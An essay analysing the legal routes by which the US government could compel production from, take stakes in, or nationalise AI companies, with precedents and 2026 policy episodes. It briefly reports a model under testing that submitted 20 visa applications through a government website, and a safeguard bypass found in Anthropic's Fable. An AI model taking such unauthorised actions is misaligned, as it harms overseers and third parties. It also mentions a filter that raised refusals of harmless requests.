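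Officials would then have to decide what to seize. Section 18 refers to a facility of the company that received the order, but AI companies rent much of their computing capacity. If Anthropic refused an order, officials could seize its offices and any computers it owned. To seize the data centres it rented, they would have to either persuade a court that these were also Anthropic's facilities or place a separate order with the cloud provider and wait for the provider to refuse or fail to fill it.

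Even after a successful seizure, officials could run the facility only to produce what the government needed. Neither statute lets them acquire the company's shares or permanently replace its directors. The government could therefore arguably obtain a copy of an existing model for military use, but it has no evident legal way to take over the whole company.

### How the government has taken over businesses before

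By Frankfurter's count, Congress specifically authorised the seizure of businesses at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952, and it set limits each time. The main precedents differ in who owned the business, who made its decisions and who paid.

| | Owner | Who decided | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | Private shareholders | A federal director general | The government paid the owners and covered the losses | Congress returned the lines |
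| Pewee coal mine, 1943 | The mining company | The company's president, as a federal manager | The company bore most of the loss | The government withdrew after five months |
| Atomic energy, from 1946 | The government | A federal commission | The government | Congress let private companies in from 1954 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | Private shareholders, with a large Treasury stake | A federal conservator | The Treasury supplied capital and later took most of the profits | It had not ended by 2025 |

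#### Railroads

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, after wartime traffic clogged the lines to the Atlantic ports. Congress had given him the power the year before. Wilson appointed the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, director general, and McAdoo ran the competing lines as one system and raised both wages and fares. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their average operating income over three earlier years, and limited how long federal control could last after the war.

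Federal control of the railroads cost the government more than a billion dollars. The unions wanted public ownership to become permanent, but Congress returned the lines in March 1920. The guarantee of average past income is a useful model for a temporary takeover of an established business. It would work badly for an AI company whose income had multiplied within three years, because the average would be far below what the owners expected to earn.

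#### Coal mines

President Franklin Roosevelt's government seized most of the country's coal mines in May 1943 to avert a strike. It flew the American flag over each mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!" At one small company, Pewee Coal, officials appointed the company's president as operating manager and told him to keep selling coal as before, according to *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the lower-court ruling on the company's claim for compensation.

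Pewee Coal lost $36,128.96 during the seizure of its mine and sought the full amount from the government. The lower court awarded $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly a wage increase. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. All nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking, even though the same man had run the mine throughout. An AI company whose chief executive stayed in office under government orders could rely on that part of the ruling.

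The justices disagreed about which losses the government had to cover. Black, writing for four of them, thought that a government that takes over a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused. Suppose an AI company is losing $1 billion a month when officials seize it, and their decisions add another $100 million a month. The government would owe $1.1 billion a month under Black's rule and $100 million under Reed's. Reed's rule is the safer guide because Black's opinion did not have a majority.

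The mine seizures settled the labour disputes only briefly. In October 1946, the government again held most of the country's bituminous coal mines, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in a case against the miners' union.

#### Atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for state ownership of a whole technology. Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it, with small exceptions for research. The Act also restricted information sharing and barred patents on atomic weapons. Private companies such as General Electric still ran plants, but as contractors. Congress allowed privately owned reactors in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964.

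Congress could do this cheaply because the army had already paid for the plants during the war. The law promised just compensation to anyone who owned fissionable material, but hardly anyone did. Private investors, by contrast, paid for today's AI models and much of the computing capacity, so the government would have to compensate them under a similar law.

#### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, were close to failure in 2008. That July, Congress passed a law that let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, become their conservator. The agency took control in September with the consent of their boards, and assumed the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. Both chief executives lost their jobs. The Treasury promised capital in exchange for senior shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary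 shares for almost nothing.

Private investors kept trading the ordinary shares but could no longer elect a board. From 2012, almost all the profits went to the Treasury. The Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that this arrangement was within the conservator's statutory powers. The government gained control and most of the financial benefit without buying out the shareholders.

No existing law provides for a conservator at an AI company, so Congress would have to pass one. The government would also find it harder to avoid compensating shareholders. A federal appeals court rejected shareholders' takings claims in 2022, partly because companies with a regulator that could place them in conservatorship had no right to keep the government out. A solvent AI company that had never had such a regulator would have a much better claim.

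Congress may at least be considering nationalisation. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. According to the analysis, this is contingency planning, and the United States is not close to formal nationalisation.

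### The price of control

Just compensation usually means the property's market value when the government takes it. For a listed company, the share price gives a first estimate. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, based on a closing price of $97. At that price, the two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The higher count may include shares that staff and investors have a right to but do not yet hold.

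Fortune reported that by December 4 the shares stood about 45% above their offer price of $83, or at roughly $120. The cost of a 51% stake on each count would be:

| | About 18 billion shares | About 13.4 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value on November 19 | $1.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 51% on November 19 | $0.89 trillion | $0.66 trillion |
| Company's value on December 4 | $2.17 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
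| 51% on December 4 | $1.11 trillion | $0.82 trillion |
| 51% on December 4, with a 30% premium | $1.44 trillion | $1.07 trillion |

The 30% premium is an assumption. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price because shareholders will not otherwise sell. In a compulsory purchase the government would not need shareholders' consent, but shareholders could still argue in court that control of the company was worth more than the market price of its shares.

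The price would depend as much on the valuation date as on the premium. *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a difference of a few hours could change the price by hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials could also push the price down by threatening the company before buying it. In a compulsory taking, courts generally disregard changes in value that the government's own project caused, but shareholders who sold voluntarily in a panic would not have that protection.

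The government could not easily buy a majority stake on the stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, only 6% to 8% of the company. Those were Class A shares, and 51% of a company's value does not always carry 51% of the votes. Before it went public, Anthropic created a trust with the power to elect a majority of its directors. If the trust still has that power, the government would not control the board even if it owned most of the ordinary shares.

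A trillion dollars is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and no president has that much money available. Taxpayers for Common Sense found that Congress appropriated at least $4.4 billion for the Defense Production Act's financial incentives in fiscal years 2020 to 2025. That $4.4 billion would buy less than 0.3% of Anthropic. Nicastro told the subcommittee that the Act's fund is not allowed to carry more than $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next.

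The government would own something valuable in return, so the net cost might be much smaller than the purchase price. That would be true only if the company still worked after the takeover, which jhallard doubts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

### Taking only the model weights

A government that wanted a model but not the company could copy the weights. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), officials would find it hard to claim that they had taken nothing just because the company kept the original.

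Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the test data it submitted to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use those data to assess rivals' products and could publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. A trade secret is valuable because its owner has the right to exclude others. Once others can use the data, the owner has lost that property, even if the owner can still use the data.

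The Court used a definition of a trade secret that covers a compilation of information giving a business an advantage over competitors who do not have it. Secret model weights fit that definition, but a company that has published its weights cannot claim them as a trade secret.

The compensation would depend on what officials did with their copy of the model. Suppose a model would earn $20 billion over its commercial life, including $200 million from the government. If officials kept their copy secret and used it only for their own work, the company would mainly lose the $200 million, though it could also claim for the added risk of theft. If they published the weights or gave them to a rival, the company could lose most of the $20 billion. Either sum is far below the price of the company, because shareholders are also paying for future models.

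Congress might be able to reduce the compensation the government would owe by legislating before it nationalises a company. Monsanto won only on data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. It had no claim for data submitted later, because by then the law specified how the EPA could use the data, and Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Congress could try the same with AI by requiring developers to deposit their weights to get a licence.

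Developers would respond by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the government take part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A licensing law for AI would therefore be legally safer if it covered only models with demonstrated dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons, than if it covered every chatbot.

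*Monsanto* also limits when a company can get a court to block a taking. The Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to stop the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress authorised officials to take a set of weights, the company would probably have to hand them over and argue about the price later. Without that authorisation, the company could seek an injunction, as the steel companies did. It would need to move quickly, because once officials had the weights, a court couldn't easily check that they had deleted every copy.

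## Where does compelled production end and nationalisation begin?

Changes in a company's daily work are a poor guide to which power the government is using. The same man ran the Pewee coal mine before and after officials seized it in 1943, yet the Supreme Court found that the government had taken it. A steel mill that has to sell its whole output to the army may change much more and still belong to its shareholders. The five questions about owners, managers, orders, losses and endings are a better guide.

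| | Compelled production | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | The same shareholders | The state, or the same shareholders if the state only replaces the decision-makers |
| Who appoints and directs the managers? | The board | The state or its appointee |
| What does the government order? | Stated goods, services or uses of capacity | Anything the managers could decide |
| Who pays and bears the losses? | The government pays the usual price, and the company bears its own losses | The state as owner, or whoever the law names if the shares stay private |
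| How does it end? | On delivery or on a fixed date | When the state sells, returns or closes the company |

The rows on managers and on the content of the order determine how most cases are classified. An official who has placed a rated order can sue a company that fills it badly, but cannot dismiss the chief executive. With that power, the official would hardly need to place orders. The content of an order determines what the managers still control. In the hypothetical order for 30 units of computing capacity, they still controlled nearly everything.

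The other rows can be misleading. Private shareholders owned the railroads throughout federal control, which lasted just over two years, so neither private ownership nor a short period of control rules out nationalisation. Pewee's owners bore most of the mine's losses while the government controlled it.

### When an order becomes an acquisition

To decide whether the government owes compensation, a court asks whether the government has acquired someone's property, not whether it has nationalised a company. An order for goods can acquire property even if the company stays private. Two cases from the First World War show who can expect payment.

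In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a government order similar to one for an AI company's whole capacity. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company during 1918 at less than the market price. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918. It told Allegheny not to honour Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the plant if Allegheny tried to. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

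The Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it. The government had taken the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform, so the contract was "not appropriated but ended". A contrary ruling, the Court said, would have required the government to pay for "an appalling number of existing contracts", because it had taken over so much of wartime industry. Allegheny, which had to hand over the steel, was entitled to just compensation.

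In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Liggett & Myers Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1927), the company had received the government's order itself. In August 1918 the Navy ordered tobacco products from Liggett & Myers at provisional prices and told it that compliance was obligatory, and the company signed its acceptance. The Navy paid $423,893.96 for goods worth $483,504.30. A lower court awarded the difference without interest, and the company argued that it was owed interest because the Navy had taken the goods.

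The Court agreed. The Navy had not consulted the company about quantity, price or delivery, so the signature was only "the expression of purpose to obey". The president could have taken immediate possession of the factory, and the Court presumed he would have if the company had refused.

Suppose the government ordered an AI company's entire computing capacity for a year. Under *Omnia*, the company's customers could not claim compensation from the government for their cancelled contracts. They would also struggle to recover anything from the company, because section 4557 protects it when it complies with an order. The company could cite *Liggett* to claim the market value of what it supplied, with interest if the government paid late.

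The government could answer that the statutes in *Liggett* expressly promised just compensation and let the president seize a factory, while Title I does neither. On that view, a rated order is a sale the company is not free to refuse. The argument would often make little difference, because the government should pay the usual price for a rated order anyway. It would matter more if the government ordered something with no usual price, such as a frontier company's whole capacity.

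The company might lose more from customers who left during the year and never came back. *Omnia* gives no remedy for these consequential losses. The rule changes if the government takes possession of the business. After the army took over a laundry's plant in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that compensation should cover the lost value of the owner's customer routes. An AI company could therefore claim more if officials ran its data centres than if they ordered everything the data centres produced.

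AI companies are also customers, since they rent much of their computing capacity. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government requisitioned a ship under construction and put itself in the buyer's place, benefiting from the buyer's low contract price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract and owed the buyer what the contract was worth.

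Suppose an AI company rents a data centre for $60 million a year, and the same capacity would now cost $100 million. If officials order the cloud provider to serve the military under a new contract, *Omnia* applies and the AI company gets no compensation for losing its lower rate. If they take over the existing contract and pay the provider the $60 million rent, *Brooks-Scanlon* applies and they owe the AI company about $40 million.

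### Ownership without control: Intel and MP Materials

The federal government became a shareholder in the chip maker Intel in August 2025 without using the Defense Production Act. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, describes an exchange of shares for $8.87 billion in federal money. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grant money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and the rest was for a programme called Secure Enclave. Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025).

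The Commerce Department holds these shares and can vote them, but it must normally vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It may vote freely on a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to keep to the agreement. The government has no board seat, according to Fortune (2025). It also gave up some control by releasing Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant, as far as the law allowed.

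One term does restrict Intel's managers. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued the government's existing shares at about $24 billion in early November, or roughly $55 each. At that price, the government would pay $8.5 billion less than the additional shares were worth, at the other shareholders' expense. That potential loss gives Intel's board a strong reason to keep the foundry, although it can still sell.

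The way the government obtained the shares looks less like an ordinary investment. Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

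Shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026, calling the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on December 10. Intel had warned investors that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorised.

Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reported that Tan, Intel's chief executive, telephoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, before the company announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. The government did not buy any of the new shares, so the sale would dilute its stake. Lutnick had no obvious right to stop the sale, but Tan had good reason to ask. The president had demanded his resignation a year earlier, although Tan kept his job. The government's influence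 may be considerable, but the board still runs Intel, so the stake is not nationalisation in either sense.

#### Shares bought under the Act

The Pentagon did use the Act for its deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths (metals used in magnets) in California. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into ordinary shares, and received a warrant to buy more shares. *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, by Mason, Sainz and colleagues, calculates that the stock and warrant together would convert into ordinary shares equal to 15% of those already issued. The Pentagon would then hold 15 of every 115 shares, or about 13% of the enlarged company. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* described the government as the largest shareholder of both Intel and MP Materials.

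The Pentagon has more say at MP Materials than the size of its stake suggests. The company needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to the board or to make certain deals involving shares or assets. The company also had to end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign customers. The Pentagon guarantees a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years, and has promised that every magnet from a planned factory will have a buyer. Managers who depend on one party for capital, prices and sales will listen to it, whatever its voting rights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that federal agencies increasingly use investments to gain such powers, including vetoes over mergers and new shares.

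The legal basis for buying shares is doubtful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon relied on section 303, the part of Title III on purchases and subsidies, which does not explicitly authorise buying shares. The government can argue that section 303 also covers developing production capabilities, and that a company can build a factory with money from selling shares as well as with a grant. But a former Pentagon official says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that Congress has given only a few agencies authority to hold equity. Earlier administrations used the Act and similar laws for loans, grants and subsidies, and she calls the shift to buying shares "potentially illegal".

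The better reading is that Title III does not let the government buy equity in companies, because Congress usually says so explicitly when it wants an agency to own them. MP Materials had little reason to sue over the government's purchase of its shares because it had agreed to the deal, though it warned investors about the "unconventional use" of Title III. Section 303 support above $50 million also needs an act of Congress, unless the president waives that requirement in an emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. A bill before Congress would permit equity purchases but keep federal holdings below 15%.

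Even on the government's reading, Title III only lets officials offer money. They cannot use it to force an AI company to issue shares or its shareholders to sell, so it cannot support nationalisation against a company's will. If a company did agree to give the government a stake, its managers' freedom would depend less on the size of that stake than on which decisions required the government's consent.

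### Control without ownership: US Steel, British Steel and Nexperia

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought all of US Steel. Trump approved the purchase on condition that the US government receive a golden share, which carries no claim on profits. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, cut promised investments, or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director.

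The Act made this possible through Section 721, which has little to do with production. It lets the president block foreign purchases of American businesses on national security grounds, so he can also set conditions for allowing them. Officials could use it when a foreign investor wants a stake in an AI company, but it gives them no power over a company with only American investors.

The golden share soon affected a business decision. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly told the company that the president would object. The share has no expiry date. It does not amount to nationalisation, because Nippon Steel owns the company and its managers make every decision outside the list. But the list covers some of the largest decisions a steelmaker makes, and a longer one could leave the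 owner with little to decide.

#### British Steel

The British government took control of a steelworks before it took ownership. The Scunthorpe plant, the last in Britain able to make steel from scratch, belonged to the Chinese company Jingye, which said in 2025 that the plant was no longer financially viable. On a Saturday that April, Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct how a steel company used its assets and send in officials to take over if it disobeyed. Jingye still owned the shares, but the government decided whether the blast furnaces kept running. This was nationalisation in the sense that the government replaced the decision-makers, although ministers did not use the word at the time.

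The arrangement lasted 15 months. In May 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to take ownership, and the company came fully into public ownership on July 16 (Naharnet, *UK nationalizes struggling British Steel*, 2026). The law is the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 (The News International, *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership*, 2026). An independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation (Kirka, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026). Jingye has said it will take legal action (Cassels, *UK nationalizes British Steel, Jingye challenges legality of takeover*, 2026).

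The British government needed a new act of Parliament for each step, just as a US president would need one from Congress. The sequence also shows why control without ownership can be unstable. A government that keeps an unprofitable plant open against its owner's wishes has to cover the losses, and may then prefer to own the plant. It would not have that reason to take ownership of a profitable AI company.

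#### Nexperia

The Dutch case is the closest foreign parallel to the Act. Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products in the Netherlands and elsewhere. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 Cold War law meant to secure essential supplies. For up to a year, his order let him block or reverse company decisions such as moving technology or equipment abroad, but ordinary production could continue.

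A court in Amsterdam went further at the request of some of Nexperia's own executives. It suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and placed almost all the shares under an independent administrator. China then restricted exports of chips from Nexperia's factory there, and carmakers ran short of them. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after talks with China. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and kept the chief executive suspended.

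The minister had a veto, much like a golden share, but the court replaced the decision-makers. It acted under company law, after finding reasons to doubt how the company was run. An American official could not count on a similar result, since a department's dislike of a company's policies is not enough to obtain an equivalent court order. Still, the minister used a law about the supply of goods to control where a company kept its technology, and an American president could try to read Title I in the same way.

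### Could repeated orders amount to nationalisation?

A sceptic could say that the president does not need to nationalise a company, because he can allocate its services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit. Commerce could order an AI company to reserve all its chips for defence work for six months, on condition that it trains only models the Pentagon has approved. Before that order expired, Commerce could issue another, with further conditions on safeguards and customers. The shareholders would still own the company and its board would remain, but officials would make all the important decisions.

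The company has a partial answer in the text of the Act. The conditions apply to allocating materials, services and facilities, which do not include a board of directors. Title I contains no power to appoint managers and excludes employment contracts, and Congress let the separate power to requisition property lapse. These limits rule out a formal takeover, but they offer less protection in the sceptic's example, where officials leave the board alone because they do not need to interfere with it.

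Commerce's rules are more useful to the company, because an order for all of one company's chips would probably breach their requirement to spread the burden equitably among suppliers. But Commerce can amend its rules, the statute's scarcity finding may not apply to computing services, and Commerce can issue a new order each time one ends, with no limit on the number.

In court, the company would cite Truman's steel seizure, which the Supreme Court struck down even though shareholders and managers had stayed in place. The government would answer that no statute authorised that seizure, whereas each of these orders would cite Title I. The company would then have to persuade a judge to consider the orders together. Its best argument would be the major questions doctrine, since Congress never clearly said that a power to allocate supplies includes a power to run a company. A judge would probably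 accept that argument if the orders covered nearly all of the company's work.

*Omnia* is less helpful to the company. Allegheny had to give the government a whole year's steel plate, under threat of losing the plant, and the Court still treated this as requisitioning steel, not taking over a steelmaker. The company could cite *Pewee* in response and argue that officials who direct everything have in effect taken possession. Even if it won, the usual remedy for a taking is money, which would not restore its control over its models.

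Past practice also suggests restraint. Recent administrations have left the allocation power almost unused and have often preferred to pay companies. The Energy Department has used the Act to offer $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). But presidents may have held back because they had no need to go further, so a court could infer little from their restraint about what the law forbids.

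These answers do not settle the case where the orders are short, frequent and individually plausible. No rule sets how many lawful orders add up to an unlawful takeover. The company would probably comply while it sued, and the first order might expire and a second replace it before a judge ruled. Courts can hear disputes that would otherwise keep expiring before a ruling, but they cannot restore the six months the company lost.

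An AI company could keep its private shareholders and still be nationalised. If officials chose its models, customers and safeguards, they would have replaced its decision-makers, whatever the orders were called. An order that took most of its chips but left the remaining choices to its managers would still be compelled production. But chips constrain nearly everything else an AI company does, so it could go from compelled production to nationalisation in a few steps.

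### One demand through four arrangements

If the Pentagon wants a model for any lawful use, but the company's usage policy forbids two of those uses, the Pentagon's options depend on which arrangement it has with the company.

With a **rated order**, the Pentagon would have to overcome the company's argument that the two clauses are part of its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon won, it would get the model without the clauses, for the quantity and dates in the order. The company could keep them in its contracts with everyone else and put them back into its next contract with the Pentagon, which might then send another rated order.

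A **non-voting stake** would give the Pentagon no right to the model, so the Pentagon would still need a contract or a rated order. Officials could call the chief executive, as shareholders do, and one who also needed export licences or federal contracts might well agree to their requests. The stake would also make some threats more costly for the government to carry out. If it owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a blacklisting that cut the share price by 5% would cost taxpayers $5 billion on paper.

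The effect of a **veto share** would depend on which decisions it covered and when the government acquired it. If the Pentagon could veto new restrictions on military use, it could stop the company from adding a third clause, but the existing two would remain. If it could veto any change to the usage policy, it might even entrench them. To get them removed, the Pentagon would have to extract a promise from the company when the share was issued, or refuse consent to something else the company wanted, such as a merger, until the company agreed to remove them.

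**Government-appointed managers** could delete both clauses from the terms of sale without negotiation, for the Pentagon alone or for every customer, and could tell the engineers to retrain any model that still refused requests. Congress would first have to pass a law putting these managers in charge. They would still have to obey surveillance statutes and would still need the engineers' cooperation.

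## Is other government pressure on AI companies nationalisation?

No government official ran an AI company in 2026, but several helped decide when a company's newest model could go on sale. Between June and December, the Trump administration invited companies to share models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two, persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another, told the industry to report incidents, and reportedly asked for a pause in some research. None of these measures was nationalisation in either sense, and there is no sign that any relied on the Defense Production Act. Only one was clearly a binding order, but it probably made companies more willing to agree to later requests.

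### Early access under the June order

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks, would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

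The order cites the president's general authority but no specific statute, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a statute. Formally, then, a company could refuse to take part.

The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else must get the model. As Just Security points out, a developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Leading companies also had their own reasons to join, since they would help write the rules and could gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

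The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check what a company agrees to when it joins or what happens if it leaves.

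### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defending against cyberattacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

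The letter relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Commerce can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

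It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One was a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, although the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Releasing technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

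The government could answer that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic had warned about this. But the rules already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this type of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein thinks it did so because existing law had not traditionally covered such access. The stronger case is that Commerce exceeded its authority, at least over people using the models online.

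Anthropic had good reason to comply anyway. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The export statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from most administrative law review, so companies have narrower grounds for suing. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, though a legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, did sue on June 23.

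The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told members of Congress that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

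Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work with its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

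That last promise resembles the set-aside of computing capacity that Commerce can order under Title I, but Anthropic offered it without Commerce having to meet the conditions for an allocation order. The company said its commitments partly continued earlier cooperation, so the controls were not the only reason for them, though they were very likely one reason.

Title I gives officials the least support when they want a company to stop selling a product, so it is unsurprising that they chose another law. For 18 days, they controlled one of Anthropic's most valuable decisions. But its other models stayed on sale, and its board still decided what to build and whom to hire.

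### A request to limit GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company. OpenAI's description was milder. It wrote that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government and was limiting the release at the government's request.

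OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to release it in stages, but not that individual customers would need approval. It said the process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest route to a full release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the limited one.

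OpenAI could legally have refused, because no one had sent it an order and the June order expressly did not require anyone's approval. But it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's model three days after release, reportedly because the competitor had turned down a request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited release.

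The practice continued after GPT-5.6. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was choosing which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

### The October directive

AI executives signed another voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists its leaders, who include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated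 with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

The task force acted within a week. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. None had gone any further. The next day the task force told all AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

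An obligation normally has a law behind it and a penalty for breaking it. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The article mentions no statute either. A company would not obviously break any law by ignoring the directive and not reporting an incident, though laws on data breaches or hacking might apply.

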